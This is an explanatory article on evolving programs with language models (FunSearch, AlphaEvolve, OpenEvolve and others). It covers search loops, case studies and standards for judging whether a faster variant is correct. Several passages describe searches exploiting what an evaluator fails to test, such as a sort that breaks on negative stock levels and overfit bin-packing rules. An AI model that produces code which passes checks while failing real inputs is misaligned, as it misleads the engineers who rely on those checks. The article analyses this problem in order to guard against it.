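# Evolving Programs with Language Models, and How Far the Results Can Be Trusted

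## What it means to evolve a program with a language model

Evolving a program with a language model means improving it through automated trial and selection. A large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text and code, repeatedly rewrites a working program. Another program runs and scores each rewrite, and those that score best become the starting material for later rounds, whether or not anyone understands how they work. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025; OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. Engineers use these systems to look for faster numerical routines, better schedulers and better rules of thumb for hard planning problems, and mathematicians use them to look for record-breaking constructions.

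Suppose a warehouse has a Python function that correctly sorts lists of stock levels in ascending order, but slowly. This function is the *base program*, P. An engineer writes an *evaluator*, a script that runs a candidate function on 200 stored lists, compares each result with that of Python's built-in sort, and measures the time. The 200 lists are the *workload*. The *score* is the number of lists sorted per second, or zero if any result is wrong. The search system prompts the LLM with P and a request for a faster version. Whatever the LLM returns is a *variant*, P′.

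One variant contains a typing error and crashes, so the system drops it. Another uses a simpler method on short stretches of the list and scores a little better than P. The system stores it beside P in the *population*, the pool of scored programs it draws on for later prompts. After hundreds of rounds, the system produces a variant many times faster than any before it. Every stock level in the 200 lists happens to lie between 0 and 999, so this variant keeps 1,000 counters, tallies how often each level occurs, and writes the levels out in order, without comparing any numbers. All 200 results match those of the built-in sort.

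If stock levels never leave that range, the variant is a real improvement. But the *input domain*, meaning all the inputs that the function has to handle, may be wider than the workload. A level of 1,000 crashes the variant. A level of −5, for an item oversold by five, is worse because the variant returns a wrong answer with no error message. Python counts negative positions back from the end of a list, so the variant adds one to the counter for 995 and returns a list with a 995 in it. P handled both inputs correctly. *Specialisation* means gaining speed by assuming something about the inputs that does not hold on the whole input domain, and the evaluator in this example cannot detect it.

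### From random mutation to FunSearch

The biological vocabulary comes from genetic programming, a much older field that breeds programs by mutating and recombining them. Its weak point was mutation, because people had to define by hand which changes the search could make. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that a good set of changes for one problem seldom suits another. A related field, genetic improvement, starts from software already in use and looks for a version that does the same job better. William Langdon and Mark Harman did much to establish it in the 2010s. The existing software also provides a standard for judging the new version.

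When an LLM does the mutation, its edits usually parse and often resemble something a programmer might try, because it was trained on a great deal of human code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit an earlier study, on code that generates simulated moving robots, with showing that an LLM paired with automatic scoring could keep improving its own results. Their system, FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics and algorithm design.

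FunSearch evolves one short function inside a fixed skeleton that the user writes. For each prompt, the system draws two earlier versions of the function from its database, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the header of version 2 with an empty body. The LLM fills in the body. The evaluator then runs the new function on a set of inputs, discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limit or produces invalid output, and otherwise stores it with a score combined across the inputs, such as the mean.

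FunSearch favours high-scoring programs as parents but still gives the others a chance. It groups together programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with a probability proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Within a group it prefers shorter programs. It divides the population into separate "islands", and every four hours it wipes the worse half of them and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used an off-the-shelf code model called Codey and drew on the order of a million samples from it. They describe the model only as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", which selection then builds on.

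### AlphaEvolve and its release as a product

AlphaEvolve works on larger programs than FunSearch, which handled ten to twenty lines of Python. According to its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), it evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs thousands of LLM samples where FunSearch needed millions, and can spend hours evaluating one variant. The paper reports gains on problems ranging from data-centre scheduling to matrix multiplication.

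Open versions followed quickly. Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve in 2025, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) also lists ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine under equal budgets. Comparisons like these rank systems by their programs' scores on set problems, which is a fair test of searching but doesn't show how a winning program would do elsewhere.

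AlphaEvolve is now a Google Cloud product. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced general release on 9 July 2026. A customer supplies a "seed program" and an evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the seed should be functionally correct but in need of optimisation, which makes it a base program in the sense used here. The evaluator runs on the customer's side. Google's service sends out variants and receives scores back, so it gets no information about anything the customer's script fails to test.

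The release announcement describes four steps: define the problem, measure candidates with a scoring function, optimise against that function, and apply the result directly in production. None of these steps is a separate test on fresh inputs. Customers report large gains in the same announcement. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, says it cut runtime by over 90% "on benchmark datasets", and the payments company Klarna reports doubling the throughput of a training pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, adds that its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

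InfoQ (2026), reporting on the launch, warned that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. This is a journalist's remark, not an experimental result, but it fits the warehouse example. Writing a good evaluator can also take far longer than starting a search. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a mathematical problem took no more than a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people work with AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

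### A checkable object or a program for future inputs

How much a weak evaluator matters depends on what the search is for. Novikov and colleagues distinguish problems where the goal is a new algorithm from problems where the algorithm is only a means of finding something else. They use this distinction to explain how flexible the system is, but it matters at least as much for how far anyone should trust the output.

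Take a packing of circles. The task is to place a fixed number of circles in a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum for one such problem from 2.6340 to 2.6358. It did so by evolving search programs, each of which had a limited time to improve on the best packing so far, but a sceptic can ignore those programs altogether. The result is a list of centres (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and radii *r*ᵢ. Each circle must stay inside the four walls, and each pair must satisfy

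√((*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²) ≥ *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ.

With 26 circles, there are 104 wall conditions and 325 pairs of circles to check. A computer can do this almost instantly, and if the arithmetic is exact, the check settles conclusively whether the packing is valid. It doesn't show whether a better packing exists. The packing is just as good even if the search program that found it is slow, opaque or useless for any other number of circles.

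FunSearch's best-known mathematical result can also be checked directly. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. FunSearch found one with 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found a set this large, but that low success rate doesn't affect whether the result is correct, because 512 vectors form about 22 million triples and anyone can test them all.

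Some programs allow a check that is just as final. AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The procedure is a fixed algebraic formula, so expanding it and comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with those of ordinary matrix multiplication shows whether it is correct for every possible pair of matrices. Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round the entries of each candidate formula to whole or half numbers so that the coefficients would match exactly. A result can be verified conclusively if a finite check covers every input, whether or not the result is a program.

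Georgiev and colleagues worked on both cases. In their "search mode", AlphaEvolve looks for one object of one size. In "generalizer mode", it must write a program that solves the problem for any size *n*, though the evaluator can test only a range of values. For one problem, on finite field Kakeya sets, they gave the evolved construction to a second AI system, Deep Think, which derived a proof that it was correct. A third, AlphaProof, then formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The proof established a general pattern that good scores over a range of *n* had only suggested.

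In most industrial uses, the goal is a program, and there is no such proof. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that a scheduling heuristic the system discovered had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The heuristic has to place jobs that nobody had submitted when the search ended. A year of live use is serious evidence that it works in Google's data centres, but outsiders cannot repeat the test. FunSearch's rules for bin packing are a better case to study because their code is public and other researchers have analysed it in detail.

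The goal of bin packing is to fit items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible. In the online version, each item must be placed as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. The two simple rules most used in practice are first fit, which chooses the first bin with room, and best fit, which chooses the fullest bin with room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins. The workload for one of its rules was 20 generated lists of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150.

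Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested this rule on a *held-out workload*, meaning inputs not used in the search. They used four standard collections of lists, each with longer lists than the last, and counted how many bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum. On the shortest lists, best fit used 5.81% more bins than the minimum and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On the longest lists, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. They evolved a second rule for item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a humped curve that resembles many real scheduling loads. On lists of 100,000 items, this rule came within 0.03% of the minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

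These tests used new lists, but the lists came from the same distributions as the old ones. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) removed that restriction, testing five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, against five hand-written ones on 6,064 lists from 12 collections. The evolved rules kept their lead on lists resembling the training data, so the original finding stands. Across all the lists, best fit came first, averaging 5.85% excess bins. The Weibull rule came last on every collection and averaged 113.21% excess bins, more than twice the minimum. FunSearch's other main rule, for sizes from 20 to 100, ranked second overall without winning any collection outright, even though its score on lists like its training data had been less impressive than the Weibull rule's.

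Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, read the code to find out what the rules do. The rule for items of size 20 to 100 puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would remain free. If no bin fits that condition, it takes the first bin that would keep more than 21 units free, so it never leaves a gap in between. This makes sense when no item is smaller than 20, because a gap of 15 could never be filled. If items of size 10 can arrive, a gap of 15 is still useful. A limit in the training data became a constant in the program, much as the range of stock levels became 1,000 counters.

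The code also suggests why this rule did so well elsewhere. In bins that hold thousands of units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21 free, so the rule mostly behaves like first fit, which is a decent general method. But when Herrmann and Pallez kept the item sizes and bins from the training workload and varied only the length of the lists, best fit did better on average below about 90 items. Keeping bins open helps only if enough items are still to come, and every list in the training workload had 120.

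## How the search loop produces faster programs

Every system of this kind repeats one short cycle. Google DeepMind gives AlphaEvolve's version as a few lines of code, which in simplified form look like this:

```
archive = [base program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt  = build(task, parent, examples, scores)
    edit    = model(prompt)
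    variant = apply(edit, parent)
    score   = evaluator(variant)
    add variant and score to archive
return the best program in archive
```

The system first chooses a stored program for the model to change, called the *parent*, and a few other stored programs to show the model alongside it. Most systems, including FunSearch, weigh score against variety when choosing these programs.

AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores, a task description and rules for the answer. An illustrative prompt in the white paper is for a program that trains an image classifier. It includes an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one with 0.862, followed by a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. AlphaEvolve can also have an LLM write instructions for the prompt, and it evolves those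 instructions in a separate database.

The model returns an edit or a complete new program. An edit pairs a passage copied exactly from the parent with its replacement, which keeps changes to a long file local. In the classifier example, the model's edits doubled the number of blocks in the neural network and swapped the training method for a related one. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model return the full code instead. Comments in the file mark the blocks the model may change, and the rest of the file stays fixed.

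The evaluator runs the new variant. To save time, it can start with a small test and run harder tests only on promising variants. AlphaEvolve's users can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single variant if they spread the work over many machines. The variant then goes into the archive with its score, or with several scores if the user cares about more than one quality. Google DeepMind found that extra scores often helped even when only one score mattered, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

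### Why the system keeps a population

A new idea often scores worse than a polished version of an old one until several more edits have fixed its problems. A simpler search that kept and improved only the best program would discard such ideas immediately. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, list how searches stalled in their experiments on computer systems. Some settled too early on a solution that no small change could improve, some kept producing near-copies, and some drifted between contradictory edits.

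MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, protects unusual programs by limiting which programs they compete with. The user picks a few features that describe a program without measuring its quality, such as its length or how much memory it uses. These features divide the archive into a grid, and each cell holds only the best program with that combination of features. In the warehouse example, a long sorting function that uses a lot of memory would compete only with similar functions. It could stay in the archive for hundreds of rounds even if a short function were twice as fast, and its ideas could appear in a later prompt.

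Islands, which FunSearch also used, work at a larger scale. Programs only occasionally move between islands, so one early success cannot take over all of them at once. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's database as inspired by both techniques. The drawback of this variety is that the system uses many model calls on parents other than its best programs.

### What the other frameworks change

According to Cheng and colleagues, OpenEvolve implements AlphaEvolve's main concepts, including the mix of several LLMs and the program database, but leaves out the evolution of prompt instructions and adds a display of the programs' family tree. Researchers often use OpenEvolve as the standard for comparison.

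ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to get more out of each model call. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) single out how it samples parents, rejects variants that are too similar to stored ones, and routes calls among several LLMs. The routing uses a bandit method, which gives more calls to the models that have recently done well while still trying the others. At regular intervals, an LLM also summarises the recent programs, draws general lessons and recommends what to try next, and the system appends these notes to later prompts (*Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, 2026).

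AdaEvolve is one of several systems that adjust the search procedure during the run. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which is built on OpenEvolve, is another. Each call to the model returns *K* different candidates instead of one. If three rounds on an island pass without a new program replacing an old one in the archive, *K* rises by two, up to a maximum of seven. If all three rounds bring a replacement, *K* falls by two, because extra candidates are less useful when the search is already making progress. Yang and colleagues report better results for the same spending on model calls, on both mathematical problems and GPU code.

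Engram departs furthest from the basic loop. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) presents it as a way to overcome two weaknesses. Evolutionary searches tend to stay close to programs they already have, and an LLM agent working through one long session eventually loses coherence. Engram therefore uses a series of agents. Each one designs, tests and analyses its own ideas, stores its code and logs in an archive, and writes its main insights into a short research digest. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads the digest. In three case studies, on tasks such as routing requests to LLMs, Engram beat OpenEvolve and several other systems.

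The best framework depends on the task and the model. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to *Barbarians at the Gate*, compared OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, a system that has the LLM analyze in writing what went wrong. It ran each framework on ten systems problems, three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3. Every framework came first on at least one problem. On the problem of minimizing the cost of sending data between clouds, GEPA found by far the cheapest solutions with GPT-5, at an average cost of 690 against 927 for OpenEvolve. With Gemini 3, OpenEvolve's solutions were slightly cheaper than GEPA's, at 708 against 720.

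### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

The white paper reports four uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's own computing systems. The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources is the simplest to write down. Each waiting job needs some processor time and some memory. For each machine with room, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule scores the machine as

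−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score, among other objectives. A machine where the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One where it would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1. The last two terms cause most of the difference, and they make sense because a machine with plenty of memory but no processor capacity left cannot accept any more jobs. AlphaEvolve found the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The 0.7% comes from measurements across Google's data centres after the rule went live.

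The second use was to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a specialised chip. This one multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved that rule without changing the multiplication itself. It scored each candidate rule by the kernel's measured running time on Google's TPU chips, using matrix shapes collected from real users. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel is one part of a much larger system.

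AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the central calculation in most LLMs, by editing code that a compiler had already optimised and that people weren't expected to edit by hand. For one configuration of one widely used model running on GPUs, the attention kernel became 32% faster and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Google DeepMind doesn't claim the same gain for other configurations.

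The fourth result is more modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit for a TPU. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption, but the white paper gives no figure for either. It also reports that other design tools later in the process caught the same improvement independently.

All four gains passed some check beyond the search score, such as a test on unseen workloads or review by human experts. Google chose to publish these successes, so they show what the method can achieve but not how often it fails.

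### A load balancer before and after

*Barbarians at the Gate* prints the code before and after one speed-up, so readers can see where the gain came from. The program is an *expert parallelism load balancer*, or EPLB. Many LLMs contain specialised sub-networks called experts, and each token, a short piece of text, passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs. Some experts receive far more tokens than others, so their GPUs fall behind while the rest wait. The load balancer spreads groups of experts over the machines, copies the popular ones, and assigns the copies to GPUs. It has to do this again whenever demand shifts, so its own running time matters.

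The base program was the open-source balancer of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Simplified, the step that assigns experts to GPUs changed as follows:

```
# Base program
for each expert, heaviest load first:
    gpu = the least-loaded GPU with a free slot
    put the expert on that GPU

# Evolved program (n = number of GPUs)
i     = positions 0, 1, 2, ... in the sorted list
row   = i divided by n, rounded down
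place = remainder of i divided by n
gpu   = place            where row is even
        n - 1 - place    where row is odd
```

With three GPUs, the evolved program sends the sorted experts to GPUs 0, 1, 2, then 2, 1, 0, then 0, 1, 2 again. Cheng and colleagues call this pattern a zigzag or snake. The GPU that gets the heaviest expert in one round gets the lightest in the next, so the loads roughly even out.

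The snake makes the evolved program fast because each expert's GPU depends only on its position in the list. PyTorch, a library for numerical work, can therefore calculate all the assignments together in a few operations on whole arrays. In the base program, each choice depends on the totals from earlier choices, so Python has to go through the experts one at a time.

However, the snake can balance the loads less evenly, because it ignores their sizes once the list is sorted. Suppose that six experts have lods of 50, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10, and that two GPUs have three slots each. The base program produces totals of 70 and 60, while the snake produces 80 and 50. Cheng and colleagues measure balance as the average load per GPU divided by the highest, so that 1 is perfect. By that measure, the base program scores 0.93 in this example and the snake 0.81. On the workload in their evaluator, both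 programs scored 0.66. *AIChilles* (2026) later found that a variant of the same balancer, evolved with AdaEvolve, balanced new workloads worse than the base program did.

Rebalancing time fell from 540 milliseconds to 3.7, making the evolved program about 146 times faster than its base program. The published speedup is a more cautious "5.0×" because it is measured against an unnamed leading AI laboratory's unpublished balancer, which took 19.6 milliseconds. The paper's figures for this comparison don't fully agree, since the two times imply a factor of 5.3 and a summary table gives a factor of 2.

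The laboratory's balancer already used the snake pattern, so OpenEvolve rediscovered the main idea. It then gained further speed from what Cheng and colleagues describe as better ordering and more adaptive reshaping of the arrays. They argue that the LLMs are very unlikely to have seen the laboratory's code in training. That is plausible, but the pattern itself is well known, and people use it to pick fair sports teams. The project's blog post, *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues), is less careful. It credits OpenEvolve with "a fundamental algorithmic improvement" and describes the laboratory's version only as avoiding explicit loops.

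The search ran for 300 iterations on five islands, using two of Google's smaller models. It took about five hours and cost less than $10. Those figures exclude the time people spent preparing the problem, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days per task. The evaluator, a 168-line simulator, replayed changes in load based on a collection of chatbot conversations and a set of school mathematics problems. Its score gave equal weight to balance and speed. The instructions for such a search can be brief. *SeaEvo* (2026), which introduces another framework and tests it on the same balancer, prints a prompt that describes what the algorithm does, gives better balance and a shorter running time as the goals, and names the function to improve.

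Progress was uneven, and many iterations produced nothing useful. The search first replaced Python loops with array operations and then found the snake, which brought no immediate benefit and sometimes made the balance worse. The large gain came only when a later variant used the snake in several stages of the algorithm. A search that kept only the current best program might well have dropped the idea before then. The search also switched back and forth between strategies for choosing which experts to copy, including copying the least-used ones, before settling on the obvious rule of copying the overloaded ones.

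When the same group repeated the task for *Let the Barbarians In*, ShinkaEvolve cut the time to 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the laboratory's balancer. Yet ShinkaEvolve had the lowest average score of the three frameworks on this task with both models, so a single record run is weak evidence that one framework is better than another.

### How much the search contributes

The balancer improved because its structure changed. To find out how typical this is, Pelleriti and colleagues collected the complete records of 121 runs in EvoTrace, a dataset published in May 2026. It covers four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which adapts its search strategy during a run), five LLMs and 16 tasks. Six of the tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as circle packing, and ten are C++ problems from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs produced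 10,672 different programs in total. None of the tasks is scored on speed alone, so the findings apply only indirectly to programs like the load balancer.

An LLM sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was *hyperparameter tuning*, which means changing numerical settings such as a step size or a threshold, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for changes to the program's architecture. The highest ratio was 3.58, for edits that added an outside software library. That figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type for which the LLM's labels did not match a human checker's. Two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so it is hard to attribute a gain to a single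 kind of change.

The searches often re-added code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The steady rise across all four frameworks and all five models suggests that the searches increasingly returned to code they had already tried, although restoring a line can be useful when it undoes a bad edit.

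Few of the programs in a run were ancestors of the final best program. That program was a median of six steps from the base program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the remaining branches as dead, which may be slightly too strong, because a program without successful descendants can still have appeared in a prompt as an example.

They also tested whether breakthroughs were repeatable. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, they gave an LLM the original prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, though they almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Much of a typical advance could therefore be reproduced from the prompt used at that point in the search, but reaching the record score also took some luck.

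The most telling experiment separated structure from settings. Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure *s* with a list of numerical settings *θ*. They took a program *s*₀ from the middle of a run, froze its structure, and looked for the settings that gave it the highest score:

*f*_BO(*s*₀) = max over *θ* of *f*(*s*₀(*θ*)).

The *tuning gap* is the final best score of the whole run minus this value. A large positive gap means that later changes in structure achieved something that tuning could not. To estimate the gap, an LLM listed the program's adjustable numbers, a median of six. Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next, then tuned these numbers using only 24 calls to the evaluator.

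Tuning improved 22 of 36 intermediate programs on mathematical tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of them with the final results of their runs, and 13 of the tuned programs equalled or beat those results. In one run on a problem about placing points in a triangle, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run raised that program's score to 0.886. Fifteen programs is a small sample, but on these tasks tuning could have replaced much of the later search. It could not have replaced the earlier search, because tuning relied on structure that evolution had already produced.

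Google DeepMind tested what evolution adds by leaving part of it out. On two mathematical tasks, it gave the model the same initial program every time instead of the model's own best earlier results, and AlphaEvolve did clearly worse for the same amount of computing. This supports building on earlier programs, but it doesn't show that a system needs islands, bandits and elaborate rules for choosing parents.

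*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested that question with two very simple methods. One asks an LLM for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without error, asks for another batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents.

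With a budget of $20 per method and problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and independent sampling did so on four. When each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten contest problems of the kind used in EvoTrace. The batch method also beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions. Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve performed about equally well at designing chains of LLM calls to solve mathematics questions, but both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which requires no search.

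This evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and Yang and colleagues warn that results vary considerably from run to run. Budgets were also small. On one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets, and they cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system performed comparably to AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. None of their four areas scored programs by running time, so it is unclear whether a simple method would have found the snake.

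Expert hints in the prompt can improve the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes such hints, for example to place circles strategically at corners and edges. The system found its best published packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. When two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the hints.

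The formulation of the problem mattered even more. On a Fourier analysis problem where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator to accept a wider class of functions in a form that was easier to optimise. With the new evaluator and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

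## When a faster program counts as correct

The warehouse program with 1,000 counters sorts stock levels from 0 to 999 correctly but gets −5 wrong. Whether it can replace the base program P depends on the input domain, *D*, and on how closely its outputs must match P's. Engineers use at least five standards to decide this, and a variant P′ can meet one and fail another.

### Five standards

The strictest standard requires the same output on every valid input:

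P′(*x*) = P(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

This is *extensional equivalence*, which concerns only what the programs return, not how they work. P itself is the *oracle*, the reference for whether an output is right. A *differential test* runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. Passing such tests on part of the domain isn't enough, because the standard covers all of it. The standard also treats P's mistakes as correct, so a variant that fixes one of P's bugs fails.

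Numerical programs rarely meet this standard. Computers round most results to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few. Optimised GPU kernels almost never match the original bit for bit, as Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, because most optimisations reorder the arithmetic. A second standard therefore allows a small difference, typically

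|P′(*x*) − P(*x*)| ≤ *a* + *r*·|P(*x*)|,

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. The checker still needs P, or a more precise version of it, and someone has to choose *a* and *r*. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes a system that searches for faster GPU kernels, sets the absolute tolerance at 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the most common 16-bit format. A fixed value like this can be too loose. If the correct outputs are all about 0.001, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts a program that always returns zero.

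It can also be too strict, because rounding errors build up in long sums. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) lets the tolerance for a sum grow with its length, to *N* × *ε* × max|*x*|, where *N* is the number of entries and *ε* measures how coarsely the number format rounds. For a million 32-bit numbers no larger than 1, this allows a difference of about 0.12, so a bug that drops an entry of 0.1 could pass. Yet in the worst case, rounding errors can add up to far more than 0.12 when a program adds the numbers one after another.

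Some tasks have several right answers. If the warehouse sorts product records by stock level instead of sorting bare numbers, two products with 40 units each can come in either order, so a variant can disagree with P and still be right. A third standard replaces P with a *specification*, a condition *S*(*x*, *y*) that is true if *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The variant has to satisfy *S*(*x*, P′(*x*)) for every *x* in *D*. Here, *S* requires the output to contain exactly the input records, with stock levels that never decrease from one record to the next. The checker no longer needs P, but *S* has to include both requirements. If *S* checked only the order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

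A fourth standard asks for equivalence only on a stated part of the domain, *A*, and uses a *guard* to send all other inputs to P:

P″(*x*) = P′(*x*) if *x* passes the guard, and P(*x*) otherwise.

If P′ matches P everywhere on *A*, and the guard lets through only inputs in *A*, the combined program P″ matches P on the whole domain. A guard that rejects some inputs in *A* only makes P″ slower, but one that lets through inputs outside *A* can lead to wrong answers. For the counting program, the guard would go through the list once and check that every level is a whole number from 0 to 999. A checker has to cover the fast program, the inputs on either side of the guard's boundary, and the fallback to P, which may run so rarely that nobody notices when it breaks.

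The fifth standard concerns costs and quality, and it applies in addition to one of the others. *AIChilles* gives exact conditions for it. On a valid workload *w*, P produces a solution of quality *q* in time *t* with peak memory *m*, and P′ produces *q*′, *t*′ and *m*′. The variant has a regression if any valid *w* exists for which

*t*′ > *F*ₜ·*t*, or *m*′ > *F*ₘ·*m*, or *q*′ < *q*.

The user sets the factors *F*ₜ and *F*ₘ, for example to ignore slowdowns of less than twofold. The quality condition has no such margin. A variant also fails if it crashes or returns an invalid result on a workload that P handles. To apply these conditions, a checker has to measure both programs under the same circumstances and include large inputs, because a difference in how resource use grows may not show on small ones.

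### Why no tool can settle every case

No tool can determine whether P and P′ are equivalent for arbitrary programs, though that would be the ideal check. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

No tool can decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case. Take any program *A*, and build a variant of the warehouse program P that first runs *A* for as many steps as the stock list has entries. If *A* has stopped by then, the variant returns an empty list. Otherwise it returns P's answer. This variant always finishes, and it is equivalent to P exactly if *A* never stops. A tool that could decide equivalence could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible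 in 1936.

Proving that two programs are equivalent requires an argument that covers every input, whereas a single input on which their outputs differ proves that they are not, and anyone can confirm this by running both. If a week of searching finds no such input, the programs may be equivalent, or the search may not have reached one yet.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a finite domain, where a checker can in principle try every input. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a method of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. One component was a lookup table with three binary inputs. Their first tests missed some of its values, so they changed the evaluator to check them all. Checking eight input combinations is easy, but a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about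 18 quintillion.

Tools can also decide equivalence if they accept only certain programs. Driscoll and colleagues built one, Volta, for GPU kernels whose sizes, memory addresses and branches don't depend on the data. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

*y*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

A faster version finds the largest number, *M*, as it goes along and works with exp(*x*ᵢ − *M*) instead. Volta runs both kernels on symbols rather than numbers, which produces a formula for each output. It then proves the formulas are equal, since the factor exp(−*M*) cancels. Driscoll and colleagues prove this method always gives the right answer for the class of kernels it accepts. On their benchmarks, which include matrix multiplication and attention, checking the formulas took less than three minutes.

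The proof covers real-number arithmetic, which has no rounding and no upper limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(100) is too large to store, so the original kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while the faster kernel handles 100 correctly. A differential test on this input would therefore report a mismatch and wrongly fail the faster kernel. Volta correctly finds that both kernels implement the same formula.

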